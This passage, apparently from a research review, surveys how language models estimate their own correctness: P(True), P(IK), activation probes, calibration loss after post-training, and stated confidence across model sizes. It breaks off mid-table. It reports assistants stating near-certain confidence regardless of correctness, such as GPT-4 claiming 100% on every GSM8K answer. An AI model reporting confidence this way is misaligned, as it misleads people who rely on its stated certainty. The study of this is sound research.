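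Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Most of the model's ability to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct was therefore present without examples, and the examples helped turn that ranking into sensible probabilities.

Performance rose further when the prompt included five of the model's own samples. For instance, the model might have to judge "James Monroe" as the third US president beside a list in which "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice. The samples helped a lot with short answers and less with long ones such as programs. Part of the gain probably comes from counting, because five samples give a rough estimate of semantic confidence and the model can favour whichever answer recurs.

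Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers whose P(True) was above 0.5. The difference grew with model size, which they took as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. By itself, this is weak evidence, because the difference can grow even if a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model labels as true 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 10% of all its answers are right, 31% of those labeled true will be right, a difference of 21 points. If 30% are right, 63% of those labeled true will be, a difference of 33 points.

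Brier scores have a similar problem. The smallest models scored well on Python functions because nearly all their programs failed, so "false" was almost always the right answer. Models of every size judged small models' answers more easily, which means the larger models had a harder job when judging their own. They still did better in almost every task. Self-evaluation probably improved with size, though the growing difference in accuracy makes the evidence look clearer than it is.

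### Predicting success before answering: P(IK)

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They trained both the extra output and the rest of the model's weights on these labels. The 52B model's AUROC depended heavily on which tasks the training covered.

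| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version ranked questions only a little better than chance, and it was very badly calibrated because it gave low scores to nearly every question. Training that included LAMBADA raised the AUROC to 0.853, so the model could learn to predict its success there, but little of what it had learned from trivia carried over. Transfer improved with model size.

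P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They had trained it only on questions without added text. Such a large rise would be unlikely if P(IK) measured only how obscure a question looks. Hints for mathematics problems had a similar effect, though wrong hints partly misled the model.

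### Probes and model size

Probes can show what a model's activations already contain because they don't change the model, whereas P(IK) training does. In 2024, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reported that information about errors is concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer, such as "Honolulu", rather than at the end of the surrounding sentence. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier results on synthetic statements held only partly, and that probes generalised poorly to text written by the models.

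In *No Answer Needed*, the broadest of the newer tests of transfer, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave trivia questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of each question, before it had written anything. Their probe, a "correctness direction", was simply the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for the rest. They then applied this direction unchanged to other subjects.

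It transferred well to questions about cities, birth years and basic arithmetic, less well to Olympic medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K, where AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. In 33 of 36 comparisons, it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did.

Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, but its advantage was modest. Averaged over the five tests other than GSM8K, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 for the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 0.78 for the 32B model and 0.80 for the 70B model. Size may not be the reason for the difference, because there was only one model at each of the larger sizes and their training differed.

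A comparison within one model family suggests instead that scale improves probe performance up to a threshold and adds little beyond it. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes on four Pythia base models to predict whether the model would recall a fact. The probes' AUROC was 0.55 at 70 million parameters, 0.84 at 1.4 billion, 0.86 at 6.9 billion and 0.85 at 12 billion. Between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, it rose only from 0.896 to 0.903.

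In Pythia, the probes' accuracy was 82% for the smallest model and 79% for the largest. Tamoyan and colleagues also report that the probes' accuracy gain over a baseline grew steadily with model size, but it grew because the baseline fell. The larger models knew more of the facts, so the split between known and unknown facts became more even. The paper also defines knowing generously, counting a fact as known if most of its tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions. The probes may therefore be detecting weak knowledge of facts that the model would still get wrong.

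More reasoning seems to make success harder to predict in advance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, would answer correctly, based on its activations before it began to write. Raising the effort from low to high increased the model's accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered a linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. That would be expected if much of the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

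### A report of no signal in a 3B model

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, January 2026) reports that token probabilities in 3-billion-parameter models carry no useful information about correctness. The evidence is a correlation of 0.035 between the top token's probability and correctness for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K.

The method can't support a conclusion that broad. It covers one model, one test and one measure of confidence, and doesn't include P(True), repeated sampling or a probe. A GSM8K solution contains many tokens, and Cataneo doesn't specify which token's probability was used. The sample size is also unclear, because Cataneo describes 500 questions but calculates the correlation from 2,000 samples. If the 2,000 include repeats of the same questions, they aren't independent.

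Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models' confidence stops matching their accuracy on multi-step mathematics. Other measures do better even in smaller models. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, though that model specialises in the subject. Cataneo's result is a reason to distrust a single token's probability after a worked solution, but it provides little evidence about what else a 3B model's activations contain.

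### Difficulty or self-knowledge

A probe could predict errors just by detecting hard questions. One test is to look for questions that people find hard but the model gets right. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes recovered the students' difficulty scores from activations (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they recovered the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

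Still, the probe for the model's success predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than the human scores did at every level of reasoning effort. As effort increased and the model solved more of the problems students find hard, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. So the signal isn't just human difficulty, though it could still be difficulty for language models in general.

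Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge by comparing two 12B models with the same architecture but different training text. They used trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, and measured P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on the others. Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but only by about six percentage points.

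At a larger scale, the difference disappears. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which MMLU questions each model would answer correctly, given only the question. Qwen and Llama predicted Qwen's successes about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's successes, so neither model had an advantage in predicting its own.

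Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this kind of test can hide self-knowledge. Their models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model's activations can predict another's errors. On full test sets, they too found that a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's. When they scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations did have an advantage on factual questions, but not on mathematics. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth.

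The factual advantage is real but tiny, at most 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers in the version of the experiment that includes Qwen3-32B. The reported figures also imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, often little better than chance. The advantage was no larger for the 32B model than for the smaller ones. Probes therefore seem to detect mostly how difficult a question is for similar models, plus a small signal that depends on what the particular model has memorised.

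This also changes how to read the transfer results from Cencerrado and colleagues. They compared their direction with a predictor that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The text-only predictor did better for five of the six models on trivia, the training data for both methods, but the direction did better for all six on cities (0.880 to 0.672 for Llama 3.3 70B). The activations therefore contain something that transfers better than the text summary, but without a probe on a second language model, we can't tell whether that information is specific to the model that answers.

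### Judging an answer without self-knowledge

P(True) faces a different objection, because the model sees an answer and may just check it. Confirming that 7 × 13 is 91 is easier than finding the factors of 91, and the check works equally well on an answer the model didn't produce. When Xiao and colleagues included the answers in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at judging Llama's answers. Qwen was also the stronger model on MMLU, at 83.5% to 78.3%. In another test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC on MMLU was 0.265 higher than Llama 3 70B's own confidence achieved.

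A model might reject its own wrong answer because it detects that it lacks the knowledge, or because it checks the answer as it would check anyone else's. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to catch errors, but it matters for the claim that a model "knows" it is wrong at the moment it answers. A model may produce a false statement with no sign that it is wrong and reject it only when a second prompt asks it to check.

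Conversely, a model may endorse a wrong answer that a probe flags. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for this in four instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, selected one right and one wrong, and asked the same model whether it believed each was correct. The informative cases are wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed and right answers that it confidently rejected.

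Lu then computed a correctness direction from the activations at the end of each answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgement. When Lu applied the direction from mathematics to questions about films, or the reverse, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected in all eight tests, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87. A direction that tracked the truth would have scored the rejected right answers higher, so the transferred direction was closer to the model's later verdict than to the truth.

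When the models in Lu's experiment misjudged an answer, the part of the signal that transferred was usually wrong in the same way. This weakens the idea that a model's activations represent the truth even when its output contradicts it. But Lu deliberately selected cases where the model's judgment and the truth conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are. The direction is also just a difference of averages, and a probe designed for one task might do better.

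### Whether the model uses the information

Models seem not to use some of the information in their activations when they answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which the right answer ranked highest according to a model's activations, yet the model repeatedly failed to produce it.

Some of the models that Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally replied "I don't know" without being instructed to. The questions they declined scored near the bottom of the correctness direction, lower than the ones they tried and got wrong. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model declines when the signal is very low and guesses when it is merely low.

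Cheang and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-3-8B act on the signal by training it to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on 1,000 guesses, it refused 82% of new questions where it would have guessed, but only 28% of those where a false association would mislead it. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on errors from false associations raised the 28% only to 33%. Training can teach a model to act on the signal where it is strong, but can't create one for errors like "Chicago".

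In reasoning models, some of the doubt appears in the text before the answer. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) counted hedges such as "maybe" in the reasoning of seven models, using summaries where the developers don't release the full text. When the reasoning contained no hedges, the answer was right 96% of the time, compared with roughly 80% overall. The ratio of hedges to phrases such as "let me check" separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as comparing ten sampled answers (0.74). Reasoning without hedges was much more common in some models than in others, making up 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries but less than 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Pandey and colleagues didn't test whether one model's hedges predict another's errors, so hedges may just mark hard questions.

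## What post-training does to the probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For each question in a subset of MMLU, OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE on the same questions rose to 0.074.

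On average, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so its probabilities changed without a matching change in accuracy. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size or training details, so the plots can't show which part of post-training was responsible or whether a smaller model would have changed as much.

### Six pairs of open models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU with six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. They tested each base model and its post-trained version with the same plain prompt, then tested the post-trained version with its chat template, which adds the markers that divide a conversation into turns. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The chat template added another 0.027 to ECE, so most of the increase in ECE came from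 the changed weights.

| Model | Base ECE | Chat ECE | Chat error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

Size made little difference to the base models' calibration, and the larger Gemma did worse than the smaller one. The chat versions improved with size, by 35% to 43%, but even the larger ones had roughly two to three and a half times the ECE of their base models.

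The last column suggests that ECE fell mostly because the larger models made fewer mistakes. Between the smaller and the larger model, ECE as a share of the error rate went from 54% to 53% in Llama, from 89% to 82% in Qwen and from about 100% to 96% in Gemma. A model that put 100% on every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and both Gemma chat models are close to that. If the chat models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their ECE, which comes to 86% and 90% for the two Llamas, 97% for both Qwens, and 99% or more for both Gemmas. On that assumption, the larger models were about as confident as the smaller ones, or more so.

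This reading assumes that the scores cover only the option the model chose, although the paper describes scoring all four. The Brier scores support the assumption. If they covered all four options, a model that is right 58% of the time, as the smaller Gemma was, couldn't have a Brier score above about 0.32. The paper reports 0.416, which is again close to the error rate.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly about their confidence. They presented each of the four options as the answer and recorded P(True), a stated percentage, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Average ECE rose from 0.096 in the base models to 0.288 in the chat versions for P(True), and from 0.393 to 0.608 for the percentages. A chat model's confidence in the four mutually exclusive options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, though the total was lower when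 the user appeared to have supplied the answer.

These figures aren't comparable with the table, or with any score for chosen answers, because three of every four options are wrong by design. A model that always replied "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, while a model that was overconfident only in its own choice could still score well by rejecting the other three options. Within this test, the larger chat models had better P(True) scores in all three families (0.655 against 0.318 in Gemma), but the ECE of the stated percentages improved clearly only in Llama.

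### A shift in level or a loss of information

High ECE after post-training could come from a general rise in confidence that preserves the ranking of answers, or from damage to that ranking. Rescaling can repair only the first problem.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

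A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on an assistant that they had trained with RLHF from their own base models. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but setting $T = 2.5$ largely fixed them on three separate tests. With two options at 0.95 and 0.05, the correction gives

$$\frac{0.95^{0.4}}{0.95^{0.4} + 0.05^{0.4}} = \frac{0.980}{0.980 + 0.302} \approx 0.76.$$

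In the same way, 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.60 becomes 0.54. The order stays the same, so AUROC does too. (With more than two options, the order of different questions can change a little.)

One temperature worked on all three tests, so RLHF had probably sharpened this model's probabilities in much the same way on each. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix, and developers have since used far more of it.

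Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether correct answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones across a wider range of models. They gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two wordings of the prompt, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models weren't reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). But AUROC was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.83).

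AUROC also rose with size within most families, from 0.57 to 0.69 between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and from 0.71 to 0.82 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. It barely changed between Yi 6B and Yi 34B. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, had the highest AUROC, at 0.86. This is fairly good evidence that larger assistants' probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better, though the comparison is complicated because each model is judged on a different set of mistakes.

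The signal can also be used to decide when a model should decline to answer. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 labeled questions to choose a minimum confidence for answering, and this threshold raised scores substantially when wrong answers lost points. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. However, they tested no base models, so they couldn't measure how much was lost.

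### How much of the ranking survives

A direct comparison with a base model does show some loss in how well uncertainty predicts correctness. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers to each question from Llama 2 7B and from its chat version, and used the spread of meanings among the answers to predict whether the model was right. On trivia questions, AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set drawn from web searches, it fell from 0.778 for the base model to 0.681 for the chat model.

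Cox and colleagues recovered about half of the loss by spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question. This raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.836 and 0.731 but barely changed the base model's. The chat model's answers apparently depended more on the wording, so it could repeat the same wrong answer to one phrasing and give a different answer to another. A careful user who asked the question repeatedly in the same words would miss this.

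*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. The study compared five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 open factual questions, and measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The base models gave wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 on 0.2–0.5% of all questions, and the post-trained models did so on 2.5–9.3%. ECE for LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 0.018 to 0.262, partly because accuracy fell by about ten points. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples disagree in meaning, fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones.

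An AUROC of 0.51 would mean that the samples contain almost no information about errors, but the way Huang and colleagues drew them may partly explain the low score. When they resampled the confident errors, they limited the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If one token has more than 90% by itself, the model can't choose any other, so repeated samples have to agree on it.

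In their counts of token probabilities, however, 89% of the post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers with confidence of at least 0.95 were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Sorting answers into just those two groups gives an AUROC of 0.72 for this model, and between 0.67 and 0.77 for the five post-trained models. The probabilities therefore still contained much of the ranking, even if it was not visible in the samples.

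The chat template also mattered more here than on MMLU. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model. After post-training, it made 1,630 with its chat template and 864 with a plain prompt. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but their counts don't support this. Without the template, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B.

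Their measure, the geometric mean of the word probabilities, may be part of the reason. If an assistant answers "The capital of France is Paris" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five words 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.88, so the filler words make the answer look much more certain than the probability of "Paris" suggests.

Post-training may not remove any information from a model's activations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares truth probes on the base version of OLMo-3, an open model family, with truth probes on versions from successive stages of post-training. Post-training lowered the probes' error at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, regardless of how many labelled examples the probes were trained on. Telling true from false isn't quite the same task as predicting a model's own mistakes, but the result is evidence against the idea that post-training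 erases the information probes detect.

### Which stage of post-training is responsible

Zhu and colleagues attribute worse calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B on two sets of example responses, cut to the same size: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration generally worsened as training went on, and Alpaca harmed it more than OpenAssistant did. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after the first pass through the data, but the gain soon disappeared.

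Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from variety, since Alpaca started from 175 seed tasks and its responses are close in meaning. The harm was much smaller with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model didn't raise ECE significantly, even after three passes. This is a weak test of RLHF because the model was already miscalibrated, the RLHF stage used the gentler LoRA method, and the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people. It does show that a small amount of reinforcement learning needn't make an overconfident model's calibration worse.

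Other results put more blame on preference training. In the comparison of three Mistral 7B versions by Nakkiran and colleagues, calibration was significantly off only after DPO. DPO's loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ is the model during it, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, and no finite gap is wide enough to minimise it. Nothing in the formula refers to how often the preferred answer is true.

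Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss to cap the gap at a level that depended on the model's uncertainty. They trained Mistral-7B this way for several passes, and it made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than a version trained with ordinary DPO. Unbounded gaps therefore cause some of the overconfidence, at least in long training runs. But when they followed a LLaMA-3.1-8B model through each stage of its post-training, instruction tuning had already narrowed the spread of its predictions before preference training widened the gaps.

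They also looked for the overconfidence inside Mistral-7B by converting the activations at each layer into token probabilities. The wrong answer had almost no lead over the alternatives until the last 15% of the layers, where its lead grew past 4 points in the model's raw scores. With only two options, a 4-point lead gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98%. The lead grew similarly for confident right answers, so the late rise alone isn't enough to identify an answer as wrong.

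In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that training on example responses repairs calibration, which seems at first to contradict Zhu and colleagues. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it on the same data in three ways: on example responses, with DPO, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question. Training on examples cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

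The difference probably comes from the data. Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven tasks they tested, and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Log loss makes a model match the frequencies in its training data, which here were real rates of success. Alpaca has no such rates. It consists of one model's preferred responses, so an assistant that matches them closely will learn to sound like a model giving its preferred response. The claim that instruction tuning harms calibration is therefore too broad, because the effect depends heavily on what the examples show.

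The untrained models in the same paper repeat the pattern from MMLU. ECE fell from 0.163 in Qwen3 4B to 0.116 in Qwen3 30B, and from 0.256 in Gemma 3 4B to 0.159 in Gemma 3 12B, but in each family it stayed at roughly the same share of the error rate. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.806 to 0.810 in Qwen and from 0.749 to 0.786 in Gemma. But GLM-4 9B was well calibrated on three of the four classification tasks, with an ECE below 0.04 on each.

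### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The GRPO result suggests that models lose calibration even when their rewards come only from automatic checks, so approval is probably not the whole cause. Xie and colleagues explain that each update moves probability towards answers with above-average reward, so over many updates even a small advantage can grow into near-certainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between gradients, in which the weight changes that would raise accuracy point in a different direction from those that would reduce calibration error.

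*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports figures for stated confidence. The experiment started with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an already overconfident assistant, and rewarded it only for correct answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, after | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Other tests, before | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
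| Other tests, after | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.53 |

On HotpotQA, ECE halved to 0.38, probably because accuracy rose and not because calibration improved. The error rate after training was also 0.38, as expected when a model reports near-certainty on every answer, and AUROC fell nearly to chance. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE didn't change either.

Training with automatic checks can therefore preserve indiscriminate confidence without any human rater. The result doesn't show that these checks create indiscriminate confidence, because the model was already close to indiscriminate before the experiment. Together with the GRPO result, it implies that human approval is at most a partial cause of what happens to confidence after pretraining, though reward models that favour confident answers may contribute.

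Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a more general cause, which is that training improves what developers measure, and developers rarely measure calibration. This helps explain why the problem persists, but not why models so consistently err toward overconfidence. Explaining that requires something like the accounts above.

### Whether these probabilities are beliefs

Wagner and Abend object to treating any of this as a failure of calibration, because an assistant's job is to give the best response. In their example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, that means predicting heads every time. Predicting heads only 60% of the time would lower the assistant's accuracy from 60% to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

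The same applies to facts. Suppose two models both think that March 22, 1958 is the most likely date of birth for the economist Mark Bils, but one states it flatly while the other adds that it isn't sure. Wagner and Abend see no reason for the two models to give the date different probabilities, since each should always give its best guess. They consider it a "category error" to call the gap between an assistant's probabilities and its accuracy a calibration failure, because the two were never supposed to match. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) similarly describes how training a model to maximise the average reward can leave it with most of its probability on single outputs.

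The argument also applies to instruction tuning if the examples are best guesses, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found with Alpaca. It also applies to P(True), because an assistant that must reply "true" or "false" does best by always choosing the more likely one. A P(True) of 0.99 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the assistant is 99% confident in the answer.

This is largely right about what a high ECE in token probabilities means. It is poor evidence that an assistant has a mistaken view of its own knowledge. But the objection doesn't imply that the ranking should disappear, because the usual penalty for drifting from the pretrained distribution keeps assistants short of the extreme that it describes. Take a question with two options, where a calibrated base model gives the likelier one a probability $p$. If a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best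 possible policy gives that option a new probability $p'$ with

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69 and 0.80 becomes 0.93. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same probabilities become 0.988 and 0.999998. The more doubtful answer still ranks lower in both cases, which would explain why Plaut and colleagues could predict errors from badly inflated probabilities. As the penalty weakens, however, both probabilities get so close to 1 that a small number of samples can't distinguish them. A real training run may also preserve less of the ranking than this ideal one, as the Llama 2 comparison suggests.

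The objection also doesn't help anyone who relies on these probabilities. A program that accepts any answer with a token probability above 0.95 will accept far more wrong answers from an assistant than from its base model, whatever the probabilities were meant to represent.

It also does not excuse a wrong percentage. When someone asks an assistant how likely its answer is to be right, the best response is the actual probability, and an assistant that is 60% sure should write "60%" every time. Wagner and Abend recommend asking for this percentage, though they accept that current models often do it badly. Stated percentages are therefore a fairer test of an assistant than its token probabilities, and the results are more damaging. Those collected by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had an average ECE of 0.608 after post-training.

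## How sure models say they are, at different scales

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected percentages for every option of each question, but someone using a chatbot is more likely to ask how sure it is of the answer it has just given. That number might be high for right and wrong answers alike, and this might not improve with scale. ECE, the figure most studies report, can't show whether either is true, because it can fall just from a model getting more questions right.

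### The first measurements

The two best-known early studies seem to disagree. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It compared the probabilities they stated when asked with probabilities estimated by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed. It used sampling because many developers didn't release token probabilities. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, against 0.078 for the sampled ones. On TruthfulQA, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut the TruthfulQA error to 0.198. The sampled probabilities were a weak baseline, though, because RLHF tends to inflate them.

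*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually a multiple of five. Stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC over eight tests ranging from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4. Repeated sampling could separate them far better. On GSM8K, agreement among five sampled answers from GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the model's stated confidence.

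Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked models for their confidence. Tian and colleagues asked for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, while Xiong and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tried 17 prompts on 11 models and found that asking for a probability gave better-calibrated numbers, particularly in the larger models. The choice of questions probably mattered too, since GPT-4 gets most trivia right and Xiong and colleagues included harder material, such as professional law.

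In one run, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K. It stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.064, even though its stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

### A model that always states 90%

Suppose a developer trains a model in three sizes, and all three versions end every answer with "90% sure". The largest gets the most questions right, but its stated confidence is the same as that of the smaller two.

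| Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.370 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.50 |

The largest version is almost perfectly calibrated by ECE, but its fixed stated confidence of 90% is no more useful for finding wrong answers than the smallest version's. If accuracy rose further, to 96%, the same 90% would count as underconfident.

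The Brier score improves as well, even though it is a proper scoring rule. For a constant confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$,

$$\text{ECE} = |c - a|, \qquad \text{Brier} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

Both terms of the Brier score shrink here because $a$ rises. If a model's confidence varied with its accuracy, a third term, called resolution, would also lower the score. Resolution is the variance in accuracy between answers at different confidence levels, so it is zero when confidence is constant. Yang and colleagues found that resolution was generally low in their 11 models because the stated confidence levels were so tightly clustered.

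Some measures that sound like tests of discrimination have the same weakness. One is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which tracks the error rate among the remaining answers as one discards the least confident. If every answer has the same confidence, the discarding is random and the error rate doesn't change, so AURC equals the error rate, which is 0.45, 0.25 and 0.12 for the three versions. *BAS* (2026) reports that larger and more accurate models generally had lower ECE and lower AURC, with many exceptions. That result is compatible with better self-assessment, but also with no change in it. Tian and colleagues' "AUC" is a related measure of accuracy against coverage, so GPT-4's 0.94 on trivia is much less impressive than an AUROC of 0.94 would be.

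### Eleven small models

Real models come close to this example. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and TruthfulQA questions with a letter and a whole number for its confidence. In Shen's source copy of TruthfulQA, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

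Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, while accuracy rose with size in every family. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more. The Qwen2.5 results show this most fully.

| Qwen2.5 | Science: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
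| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
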